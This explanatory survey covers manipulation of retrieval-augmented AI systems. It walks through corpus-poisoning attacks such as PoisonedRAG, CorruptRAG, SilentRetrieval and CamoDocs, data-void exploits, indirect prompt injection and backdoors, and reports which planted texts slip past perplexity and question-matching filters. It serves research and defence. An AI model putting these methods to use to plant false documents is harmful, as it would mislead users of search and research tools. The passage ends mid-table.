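# Document manipulation to mislead users of retrieval-augmented language model systems

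## How retrieval-based systems answer, and how documents can mislead them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, writes an answer from them. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews that Google places above its ordinary search results all work this way, as do many assistants that companies run over their own files. This design is vulnerable because anyone who can write or edit the documents can influence what users read, even without access to the model or the company that runs it. People do this to make sales, commit fraud, spread propaganda or cause mischief.

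The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). A language model on its own stores facts in its parameters, the numbers set during training, where they are hard to inspect or correct. Lewis and colleagues connected a model of 400 million parameters to a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. They showed that replacing the copy updated the system's knowledge without retraining. The ability to change what the system knows by changing its documents was the design's attraction, and it also makes false documents useful to manipulators.

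### From question to answer

Google's guide for website owners, as of July 2026, gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Most products take much the same steps to get from that question to a written answer. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) traced these steps through ten products, five commercial and five open-source, chosen in September 2025.

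The system first decides whether to search. If it searches, it usually rewrites the question, as eight of the ten products clearly did. Google's system turns the lawn question into several simultaneous searches, such as one about herbicides, one about removing weeds without chemicals and one about preventing them. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* (August 2026), ChatGPT sends one or more targeted queries, looks at the results and may then send narrower ones. It can also use the user's rough location or saved preferences when wording its queries. The search engine therefore often receives different words from those the user typed, and anyone writing a page to match the query has to guess its wording.

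AI search products then retrieve documents by passing the queries to a search engine or to their own index. Systems built on a private collection more often compare meanings numerically. One network converts the question into a list of numbers, another does the same for every passage, and the system returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Lewis and colleagues retrieved five or ten passages per question in training. Many products then re-rank the results, scoring each one again for relevance and discarding the weak ones.

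The model may still not receive everything that survives. Some systems pass along whole pages, and others pass only the short snippet shown with a search result. A length limit may cut off the end of a long page, so a page that ranked well can contribute nothing. Finally, the system puts the question and the selected passages into a single input, the model writes an answer about weeds, and the product adds links to the pages that are supposed to support it.

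### Who can write to the sources

A retrieval-based system's exposure to manipulation depends first on who writes the documents it reads. The most closed systems read from a fixed collection, such as a hospital's guidelines or a firm's internal files. In these systems, according to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), the operator usually knows the sources in advance, few people have write access, and each question triggers one retrieval. An outsider has to get text past a curator, but an employee may not have to. A collection copied from a public site is less closed than it looks, because it includes whatever the site's contributors had written by the day it was copied.

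An AI search product is a consumer service that searches the web and returns a written answer with citations. Almost anyone can add to the sources it searches. A manipulator can publish a planted document, which is a new page put up so that a system will retrieve it and repeat its claims, or create an edited document by adding misleading text to an existing page, such as a forum thread. Publishing a page is easy, but getting it found is hard. Zhang and colleagues point out that this difficulty supports a conventional search-optimisation industry worth more than $80 billion a year. According to Google's guide, mass-producing pages for every variation of a search, mainly to manipulate its AI answers, also breaks the company's spam policy.

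A deep-research agent reads the same open web but runs many searches for one question and writes a long cited report. Zhang and colleagues found that this searching dilutes any single page less than one might expect. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink). Sites that any member of the public can add text to, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, supplied 17–23% of the URLs retrieved. For the commercial Gemini Deep Research, such sites supplied 12.1% of citations. Some of these pages came up repeatedly for different questions on the same topic.

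### The two conditions

An attacker with write access to the documents can mislead users only if the system retrieves the misleading document for a question someone asks and the model follows that document when other evidence contradicts it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition in *PoisonedRAG*, and most later work keeps the division in some form.

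The mathematics of the original design shows why both are necessary. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for a possible answer and $z$ for a retrieved passage. In one of their two versions, Lewis and colleagues computed the probability of an answer as

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over the $k$ passages that the retriever ranks highest. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the model writes answer $y$ when it works from that passage. Suppose a false passage gets a weight of 0.2, and the model would turn it into the false answer nine times in ten. The passage then adds 0.18 to the probability of the false answer. If either factor is zero, it adds nothing. Later systems generally give the model all the passages at once, so the sum no longer describes them literally,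 but a document still has to clear both hurdles.

A planted document can be retrieved without leading the system to a particular false answer. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, produced passages that some retrievers returned for a very wide range of questions, including questions not used to create the passages. Most of the text read unnaturally, though, and gibberish does not supply a specific false answer for the system to repeat. A persuasive false article does supply one, but it cannot affect the system's answers if no query retrieves it.

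The retrieval condition is easiest to meet where there is little competition. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) coined the term "data void" for a topic or phrase on which little or no reliable material exists online. A search engine still has to return something for these searches, and the results can be poor. Their mildest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. In February 2018, the first page of results for it consisted mostly of automatically generated weather and property pages, and Bing had almost no record of anyone searching for it.

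Voids can also open suddenly. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people began searching for the town's name, which almost nobody had searched for before. Within hours, activists on Twitter and Reddit had falsely tied the attack to the left-wing Antifa movement, and the claim had reached the first page of results and the search suggestions. In other cases manipulators prompt the searches themselves, by repeating an odd phrase on the radio or in a forum and urging people to look it up. Golebiewski and boyd doubt that deleting bad pages helps much, because new ones fill the same gap unless somebody publishes something better.

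In a system that writes answers, a data void makes a misleading document more likely both to be retrieved and to influence the answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement with an invented name is safe for a child. Every page about it comes from the seller, so the system retrieves only those pages and the model has no contrary evidence to weigh.

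When documents contradict each other, a model's answer can depend on who the documents are attributed to. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They built 7,440 pairs of tables, identical except for one detail, and asked each model which version was right. The tables described fictional people, places and products, so the models could not rely on facts from training. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probability of each answer moved. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts, a broadly reasonable order.

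When the table from the social media account appeared twice, all 13 models switched from the government's version to the account's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points, even though no second source had confirmed it. When two different accounts each supplied a copy, the shift was 34 points. When Schuster and colleagues named both accounts above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government's version. The repeated text seems to have mattered far more than the number of sources behind it. The models also did not often decline to answer. When the tables carried no attribution and the models could choose to say that the question could not be settled, seven of the 13 gave that option a probability below 3%.

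The experiment used multiple-choice questions about bare tables, and the models, which newer ones have since surpassed, were not given the chance to reason step by step. The effect could be quite different in size in a current commercial product. But the experiment does show that a model can rank sources sensibly and still abandon that ranking for a reason unrelated to credibility.

### False claims, instructions, training data and honest error

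A wrong answer from one of these systems can have several causes, which press coverage tends to conflate. In the manipulation described so far, a document states something false and the model repeats it as it would any other retrieved text. The usual technical term is *corpus poisoning*, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in October 2023 for passages inserted to manipulate the retriever. Researchers have since extended the term to include text meant to change the answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes such text as declarative misinformation, to distinguish it from commands.

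In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions to the model inside a document. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing's chat service, which then ran on GPT-4. Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. The model receives both as text, and may follow a sentence that its designers meant it only to read. The harm can go well beyond false answers, for example to stolen data. A filter can look for text that gives orders, but it can't detect false claims this way, because a false statement about a supplement has the same form as a true one.

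Training data poisoning happens earlier, when someone alters the material a model learns from and the change ends up in the model's parameters. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a variant called a backdoor, which stays inactive until a particular trigger appears in a question or a retrieved text. Removing the original document does not fix a model that has already trained on it, whereas a planted page stops affecting new answers once the system can no longer retrieve it.

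Documents can also mislead these systems when nobody intends them to, as in the best-known case. In May 2024, within weeks of its release to everyone in the United States, Google's AI Overviews feature suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. 404 Media, a technology news site, traced the advice to a joke that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. The user did not plant the joke to fool AI Overviews, which did not exist yet. Another answer drew on satire about how many rocks a person should eat, which a geological software company had republished on its website. In *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the same month, Google called the rocks question a data void because practically nobody had asked it before and hardly any page treated it seriously.

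Google also argued there that its overviews generally do not invent things, and that their errors come from misread queries, misread language or a shortage of good pages. This is a fair account of the glue answer, but not a very reassuring one. The system found a relevant document and reported it faithfully, which is what a manipulator would try to make happen deliberately, though here it happened by accident. Google responded by limiting satire and user-written content in its answers, but Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue advice still appeared at times.

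Other honest errors occur when the sources are sound but the answer departs from them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and broke them into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that only 56.7% of cited statements were supported. The health questions were longer and more clinical, and the study used a different automatic checker, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Many unsupported claims reach users with no manipulator involved, so one bad answer is weak evidence of manipulation.

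### What a written answer hides

False pages existed long before AI answers, but people who used search engines had some protection because the list of results could show how weak the sources were. A page of results for the invented supplement would look suspicious because, as Guerra and colleagues point out, it would show an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source. The results for Harrold-Oklaunion looked similarly thin. An AI answer turns the same few pages into fluent paragraphs with a handful of links, and it can read as smoothly when it is based on one page as when it is based on twenty. A product can warn that the evidence is sparse, but readers then depend on the product to detect this.

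The reader also loses the chance to compare sources, because the system has already chosen them. Scrolling down to the ordinary results does not fully restore it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. The evidence is mixed on whether the system chooses worse sources than the old ranking did. Xu and colleagues scored the cited domains as more credible on average than the first-page results. Agnoli and colleagues, who checked individual health pages for features such as named authors and dates, found the cited pages weaker on four of six criteria.

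Citations are meant to offset these problems by letting readers check an answer against its sources, but few readers seem to do so. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Agnoli and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that users rarely compare an overview with its sources. Checking is not always possible, because some overviews cite no sources. In the health audit, this was true of 17.6% of the overviews for high-risk questions and 6.4% of those for low-risk ones.

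## How success is measured and against what baseline

Researchers usually report the result of a manipulation experiment as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system produces the outcome the manipulator wanted. They define that outcome separately for each study, so two nearly equal rates can describe different events. Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 30.7% for one open-source research agent, counting reports that named an invented product or business. Guerra and colleagues report 31.0% across three commercial models, but they also count answers that listed a planted page as a source without repeating anything from it.

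### Exposure, citation and mention

In every run of their simulated tampering, Zhang and colleagues recorded whether three events occurred: exposure (the altered text reached the system), citation (the finished report linked to the altered page), and mention (the report named whatever the text was promoting).

Ordinary probability connects exposure to mention. Write $E$ for exposure and $M$ for mention:

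$$\Pr(M) = \Pr(E)\,\Pr(M \mid E) + \Pr(\text{not } E)\,\Pr(M \mid \text{not } E)$$

The second term covers reports that name the product even though the altered text never arrived. The products were invented, so this did not happen in any run, and the formula shrinks to

$$\Pr(M) = \Pr(E) \times \Pr(M \mid E)$$

Co-STORM, running on the older model GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the altered text in 60.6% of its runs. Its report named the product in 50.6% of those runs, which gives the 30.7% figure (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307).

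These two factors correspond to the retrieval and generation conditions, and separating them shows where the manipulation failed. In 39.4% of runs, the text did not reach Co-STORM. In another 29.9%, it did, but the report did not mention the product. Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it received the text, so the citation rate was also 60.6%, about twice the mention rate.

Systems can also rank differently by overall rate than by rate after exposure. After receiving the text, STORM, a related agent, named the product 48.6% of the time, slightly less often than Co-STORM. But STORM received the text more often (76.2%), so its overall mention rate was higher, at 37.1%.

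### Counting answers from live products

Researchers who test live products can rarely observe exposure, so they count what appears in the answers. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published articles on public websites in April 2026 and questioned ten AI search products about them for a week. Each article contained markers, distinctive invented phrases or numbers that let researchers trace a planted document into an answer. They then calculated two rates:

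$$\text{cite rate} = \frac{\text{answers that link to at least one planted article}}{\text{all answers}}$$

$$\text{marker appearance rate} = \frac{\text{answers that contain at least one marker}}{\text{all answers}}$$

An answer counts towards the marker appearance rate whether or not it links to the article.

Guerra and colleagues instead put each answer into one of four categories. An answer "used" the planted page if it repeated the page's content without a link, "cited" it if it gave both the content and a link, and "listed" it if it gave only the link. The page was "absent" if neither appeared. Of 504 answers, 144 cited the planted page, 5 used it and 7 listed it, while the page was absent from 348. The first three groups total 156, which gives the 31.0%.

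Guerra and colleagues coded an answer as "cited" when it contained an inline link to the planted page. The term is formally stricter here than in the other two studies, where a link is enough, but this coding rule makes the difference smaller in practice.

### What the rate is a share of

The choice of denominator can change a result as much as the choice of event. Liu and colleagues collected 1,004 answers during the week, and 176 of them linked to a planted article, a cite rate of 17.5%. Many of the other answers came before the product had picked up any of the articles, so the researchers also calculated the rate using only answers from the day a product first cited an article on a given topic onward. That left 375 answers across the three topics, and the same 176 made up 46.9% of them.

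The numerator cannot change, because no answer cites the articles before the first citation. The denominator shrinks because it excludes the early days and every pairing of product and topic that never produced a citation. The marker appearance rate also rises, from 7.5% (75 of 1,004) to 19.5% (73 of 375). Liu and colleagues warn that rates calculated in these two ways are not directly comparable. The 17.5% estimates how often a person asking during the first week would have received a link to a planted article. The 46.9% estimates how often this happened once a product had started citing the articles, and does not measure how hard it was to get a product to start citing them.

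Leaving out a group that always fails has a similar effect. Guerra and colleagues put 15 of their 56 pages on new sites that they did nothing to help search engines find, and none of these pages surfaced. Excluding them raises the success rate from 31.0% to 42.3%.

Researchers can also count topics instead of answers, which can make an attack look much more successful. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, Liu and colleagues found that 32.4% of answers linked to a planted article. They also report success on nine of the ten topics, but they counted a topic as a success if even one of its 210 answers contained a link or a marker.

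### What to compare the rate with

The most basic baseline is a clean run, in which the system answers the same question from unaltered documents. Without it, errors that would have happened anyway can be mistaken for successful attacks. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested five models as search agents with no forged documents present. On sets of 100 questions, the models answered between 68 and 93 correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lowest, so counting every wrong answer as a successful attack would have given a 32% success rate against it before any documents were forged.

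Clean runs are also necessary when the text promotes something real. Suppose an agent recommends a certain restaurant in 20% of clean runs and in 35% of runs after someone has edited a forum thread. The edit accounts for only 15 of those 35 percentage points. One clean run per question may not be enough to establish the baseline, because research agents word their searches differently each time and reach different pages.

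On the live web, researchers cannot run a clean version and an altered version side by side. They check instead that the products knew nothing of the topic before publication. Liu and colleagues put this as a formula. For a topic $t$ and $N$ products,

$$\text{PKD}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t)$$

where PKD stands for prior knowledge density, and $S_i(t)$ is 1 if product $i$ already makes a specific factual claim about the topic and 0 if it does not. They required a value below 0.05. With ten products a single such answer would give 0.1, so in effect none could know anything. For topics that people already discuss, they applied the same test to the markers.

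Guerra and colleagues put 23 of their 56 topics to ChatGPT before launching any pages. In 17 cases it denied the claim or the existence of the thing, and in six it connected the question to some real concept. They report a 0% success rate before launch, which was inevitable because success required a page that did not yet exist. Three of the 23 answers contained unsupported claims, which is more informative because it shows that a model can produce such claims about a non-existent topic without a planted page. Researchers therefore need distinctive markers to tell the model's fabrications from their own.

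Other baselines isolate one feature of the manipulation. To learn whether the hosting site matters, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles with the same structure, length and timing, and put the two articles in each pair on different sites. The paired articles differed only in their markers and the side they took, and the researchers varied which site got which side. Their test of whether more articles bring more citations was weaker because they used a different invented topic for each number of articles, so any difference in citations could have come from the topic.

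An unoptimised page can serve as the baseline for generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing content so that AI search products cite or repeat it. Guerra and colleagues built 46 pages with features that earlier research had linked to citation and 10 without them, and found no significant difference in success. This is good evidence against a large effect, but with only 10 plain pages the study could have missed a small one. Without the plain pages, they might have credited the optimisation with successes that would have happened anyway.

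The right baseline for judging whether AI-written answers have made manipulation worse is a conventional search engine. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compares the two kinds of search. According to Guerra and colleagues, such studies show that AI products cite a wider range of sites than traditional search does, but their findings conflict on whether the answers are safer. The 31.0% rate that Guerra and colleagues report covers only AI answers, so it does not show how often the same planted pages would have appeared in an ordinary list of results, or how many people would have clicked on them there.

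### Why commercial products are hard to measure

Companies that sell commercial products hide most of the retrieval step. For OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents, Zhang and colleagues could see only which pages the reports cited, so they treat those pages as a lower bound on what the agents retrieved. The actual number can be much higher. Among the products that Guerra and colleagues studied, only ChatGPT exposed records of the pages it had retrieved. For a set of difficult research questions from September and October 2025, those records contained 229 cited pages and 9,358 retrieved but uncited pages, about 40 for every cited page.

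When a planted page does not appear in an answer, outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether the product failed to retrieve it or retrieved and rejected it. They can measure $\Pr(M)$ in the formula above but not its two factors, so a product that looks resistant may only be slow to index new pages.

The same question can also produce different answers on different days. Guerra and colleagues repeated their questions daily and recorded whether each planted page was cited, listed or absent. Over the last five days, this outcome stayed the same for 66.1% to 76.8% of topics, depending on the model. Even between the final two runs, it changed for 14% to 18% of topics. They waited until the outcome matched the previous run for more than 80% of topics on every model, and took their results from that run, 25 days after launch. These results fairly represent the settled state, but results from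 the first week might have been different.

Indexes take time to reflect changes on the web, and the delay differs between products. Google indexed most of those pages within 48 hours, but crawlers associated with AI companies took ten days to reach the ones whose traffic the researchers could monitor. In the April 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the first citation took from one day to more than five days to appear. A short test can therefore count a delayed success as a failure. Because of the same lag, some products kept citing the articles for days after the researchers deleted them.

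Companies also replace the models behind a product, often without changing its name. Guerra and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Sonar Pro, and newer models have since overtaken them. Liu and colleagues expect their exact percentages to drift as products change, but they think each product's heavy reliance on a limited set of sites will last longer.

A study that tests only the programming interface (API) a company sells to developers may not describe what the public sees, because the company's consumer product may behave differently. APIs are tempting to use because they are much easier to test automatically. Guerra and colleagues first compared the APIs with the consumer products and found that they matched for Gemini and Perplexity but not for ChatGPT, so they questioned ChatGPT through its website.

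### How certain a rate is

A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well, and it narrows as researchers collect more answers. If they repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

Yuanbao, one of the products Liu and colleagues tested, gave five answers about an invented concept after its first citation, and all five linked to a planted article. Its cite rate is 100%, with an interval from 56.6% to 100%. Liu and colleagues used Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. When all $n$ trials succeed, its lower limit is $n/(n+3.84)$, which here is 5/8.84, or 56.6%. A product that cites the articles only slightly more than half the time could therefore still get a perfect score on five answers. The 17.5% rate comes from 1,004 answers, so its interval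 is much narrower, from 15.3% to 20.0%.

That narrow interval overstates the certainty of the result because its calculation treats the answers as independent. The 1,004 answers concern only three topics, and a product asked about the same topic on consecutive days will often draw on the same pages. The interval also does not predict results for a fourth topic. In the follow-up with ten topics, the number of products that cited an article ranged from none to eight out of ten.

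Guerra and colleagues collected 504 answers from 56 pages, nine for each page. The answers were not independent, because if a search engine never finds a page, all nine of its answers fail together. Their statistical model therefore allowed some topics to be easier to exploit than others. After accounting for the factors they had varied, they estimated that nearly 37% of the remaining variation lay between topics, so nine answers about one page provide considerably less evidence than nine answers about different pages.

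### Being cited and misleading someone

An answer can link to a planted page without misleading anyone, because it may express doubt about the page or reject it. Guerra and colleagues found that 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used their pages included a warning, for example that nobody had confirmed the claim, and 109 did not. Of all 504 answers, 31.0% counted as successes, 29.6% cited or used the planted page, and 21.6% did so without a warning. The last figure comes closest to what most people would call misleading, but it may be a little low because any caveat near the citation counted as a warning, even a remark that the source was not official.

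Automatic word matching cannot distinguish a recommendation from a warning. Zhang and colleagues counted a mention whenever a report contained the invented name, so even a warning against the product would have counted. Liu and colleagues state that their two rates measure neither factual correctness nor persuasion.

To separate adopting a claim from quoting it, somebody has to read the answer. Researchers often give this task to another language model, which acts as a judge and follows written criteria. The judge used by Wang and colleagues chose between four outcomes:

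- The agent adopted the forged document as evidence.
- It declined to answer because the forged document conflicted with genuine ones.
- It rejected the forged document and answered correctly.
- The forged document had no influence.

The judge looked first at the agent's conclusion. If an agent quoted the false claim to explain a contradiction and then declined to answer, the judge did not count the claim as adopted. More debatably, the judge counted a correct answer as adoption if it relied on the forged document. This is a sensible way to measure whether an agent reasons safely, but it means the attack success rate includes some answers that would not have misinformed the reader.

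How refusals are counted matters even more. In one test on 100 questions, Qwen3-Max adopted the forged claim 18 times and declined to answer 76 times because of a conflict. The manipulator's success rate was therefore 18% if the aim was to spread a falsehood, and 94% if the aim was only to prevent a correct answer. Wang and colleagues are right to report the two rates separately, but they probably inflated the number of refusals by instructing the agents to decline whenever documents clearly contradicted each other and not to judge which one was more credible. A commercial product without that instruction might answer correctly more often, or repeat the falsehood more often.

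Model judges also make mistakes. Guerra and colleagues needed one to find answers that repeated content from a planted page without linking to it, so they compared four models on 38 answers they had checked by hand. Only three of the 38 contained such content. Two of the models missed one of the three and wrongly flagged three other answers. The researchers chose ChatGPT-5.2 and checked every answer it flagged, which removes false positives but does not recover answers the model missed. They counted a claim as used even if the answer reported it with doubt, and excluded it only if the answer denied or ignored it.

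## Laboratory experiments on fixed document collections

Researchers can avoid the secrecy of commercial products by building their own system over a fixed collection, a copy of documents that nobody else can change. They choose the retriever and the model, add the planted documents, and see every passage the model receives. This lets them measure separately how often the system retrieves a false text and how often the model then follows it. However, their choices also determine how hard the manipulator's job is, and published success rates depend heavily on them.

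### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Most later work builds on PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025. They used three standard question sets, each with its own document collection. Natural Questions and HotpotQA come with 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO with 8.8 million passages from web pages. From each set, they drew 100 questions with one short factual answer. They used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question, then added five texts supporting that answer to the collection. The system retrieved five passages per question, and an attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared in the response.

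With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Without planted texts, the PaLM 2 system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly. Across all eight models tested, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the attack's success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. In these attacks, the manipulator knew nothing about the retriever.

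Zou and colleagues also planted five texts of several other kinds. The table gives their results for Natural Questions with PaLM 2.

| Planted texts | Share of the retrieved passages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the question, with no false claim | 100% | 3% |
| Gibberish optimised for retrieval (the 2023 method of Zhong and colleagues) | 99% | 1% |
| Instructions to the model | 73% | 62% |
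| False text with no help to get it retrieved | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 97% |

The first two rows show that getting a document retrieved achieves almost nothing by itself. Plain false text did much better, and on HotpotQA its success rate was 100%, compared with 99% for PoisonedRAG.

The middle column also makes the main result less surprising. PoisonedRAG texts filled 96% of the places in the model's input, so the model rarely had a correct passage to compare with them. When the researchers retrieved more than five passages, genuine text filled the extra places and the success rate fell. The experiment is strong evidence that models repeat a claim when nearly all the retrieved documents support it, but much weaker evidence about what they do when documents disagree.

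The attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions in a larger collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. It succeeded less often against two designs that assess retrieved text before relying on it (73% to 87%), and least often against an agent that could search several times (52% to 72%).

Zou and colleagues tested some simple defences too. Rewording the question before the search lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicate texts changed nothing, because the planted texts all differed. They also tried filtering by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and tends to be high for garbled writing. A filter strict enough to catch most planted texts also removed many genuine ones.

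### Fewer texts, better prose and more questions

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in a system with no planted texts. For most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages were relevant to the answer. Five planted texts per question therefore outnumber the genuine evidence, but they are harder to place and easier to notice than a single text. The paper's proposed attack, CorruptRAG, adds one text per question, which has to prevail over the correct passages rather than displace them.

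A single text can be enough to mislead a system, but estimates of the success rate differ widely. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, re-ran PoisonedRAG with one text per question, and the success rate on Natural Questions was 48.2%, compared with 97% in the original experiment. Part of the gap comes from stricter scoring. Qian had GPT-4 judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. Word matching, which Zou and colleagues had used, would have given 64.3%. The model and the collection also differed.

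Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, got a much higher figure for CorruptRAG. They tested it on GPT-5.4-mini in a system that re-ranked its search results. One CorruptRAG text per question succeeded for 82.4% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 61.3% for ten PoisonedRAG texts per question. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), another study of single planted documents, the most effective attack varies with the model, which may explain some of the disagreement.

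Qian's own attack, also called SilentRetrieval, produces single texts that read naturally. With Llama 2, it succeeded on 57.5% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 62.8% for Joint-GCG, an earlier method that is not designed to keep the text fluent. Natural prose therefore seems to lower the success rate only slightly.

Other researchers have tried to create planted texts that work on more than one question. Some of these attacks try to make the system refuse every question that contains a chosen word, so they withhold information instead of spreading a falsehood. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared three such attacks on Natural Questions. One succeeded 99% of the time, but it assumed the manipulator could read both the collection and the retriever's parameters. The other two assumed access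 only to the retriever and succeeded 35% and 0% of the time.

Even a text written for one question may not work if the question is reworded slightly. Qian also tested three rewordings of each question. The false answer persisted across all three for 38.9% of questions, compared with 57.5% for the original wording alone.

### Whether people and filters notice

Qian asked ten people with experience in language-processing research to rate 600 documents for fluency, coherence, plausibility and suspiciousness. A quarter of the documents were genuine, and the rest came in equal parts from three attacks. A document counted as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating reached 4 out of 5.

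| Documents (150 of each) | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 7.3% |
| SilentRetrieval | 14.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, as rebuilt by Qian | 56.7% |
| The 2023 method of Zhong and colleagues | 83.3% |

The raters flagged 22 SilentRetrieval documents and 11 genuine ones. If the two kinds were equally suspicious, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.064), which misses the usual 5% threshold. Qian rightly does not conclude from this that readers cannot tell the documents apart, and notes that a larger sample might reveal a real difference. The raters also scored the altered documents somewhat lower for fluency and plausibility. The mix of documents may have helped SilentRetrieval, because a slightly odd passage looks better next to gibberish. But the raters were looking for suspicious text, which most people who maintain a document collection do not do constantly.

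The figure for PoisonedRAG needs more caution because Qian's reconstruction may not match the original planted texts closely. Qian's version had an average perplexity of 412.6, against 28.4 for genuine passages, so a simple filter should catch it easily. Zou and colleagues, who measured perplexity differently, had found that it barely separated their planted texts from genuine ones. The original texts might have fooled more of the raters.

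Automatic filters did worse than the raters at some tasks and better at others. A perplexity filter caught 94.2% of Joint-GCG texts but only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval texts. Two detectors based on subtler statistical signs caught 31.6% and 34.2% of the SilentRetrieval texts.

Jung and colleagues found a check that needs less computation and works against older attacks, many of which repeat the user's question in the planted text to get it retrieved. Discarding documents that closely match the question's wording cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a third attack to below 12% in every test. The researchers then designed CamoDocs, an attack that mixes false material with accurate material and does not repeat the question. With the check in place, it still succeeded for 75.5% of HotpotQA questions on GPT-5.4-mini. However, its texts are less readable than those of the attacks the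 check catches. They have an average perplexity of about 400 and contain visibly garbled sentences that a human curator would probably notice at once.

Results from one collection may not carry over to another. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that the difficulty of detecting planted texts varied by a factor of 13 to 62 between collections. A filter tuned on Wikipedia passages could therefore perform differently on a company's technical manuals.

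### Which evidence models follow

Once a planted text reaches the model alongside genuine ones, the result depends on what makes one document more convincing than another. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this with real web pages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and recorded which side it took. Each paragraph $p$ faced at least five opponents, which gave it a win rate:

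$$\text{win rate}(p) = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the model sided with } p}{\text{all comparisons between } p \text{ and opposing paragraphs}}$$

Paragraphs closer in meaning to the question won more often with four of the five models, all except GPT-4. The researchers then edited paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references or adopting a neutral tone, which people tend to find credible, had no effect or lowered the win rate slightly. Edits that tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised it considerably. This helps manipulators, because relevance to the question also helps get a document retrieved.

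Wan and colleagues removed web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little information about where each claim came from. Their finding therefore does not show that models ignore sources. When Schuster and colleagues later attached invented sources to conflicting tables, the models favoured institutional sources, but repeating the competing information overrode this preference.

A model's own assessment of evidence is also a poor guide to its behaviour. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, and the ratings were only weakly related to the win rates. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had shown when answering questions.

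Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured this gap in 13 systems, including some much newer ones. In their invented scenarios, one source reports A and another reports B. One of the sources has been right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in only four. The researchers asked each system which source had the better record and, separately, which report it would go with. They then swapped the records and calculated how far the choice moved:

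$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{B's source has the better record}) - \Pr(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{A's source has the better record})$$

A system that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The last column below is from a related test of how much choices changed when reports were based on separate observations instead of a shared one.

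| System | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of independent evidence (points) |
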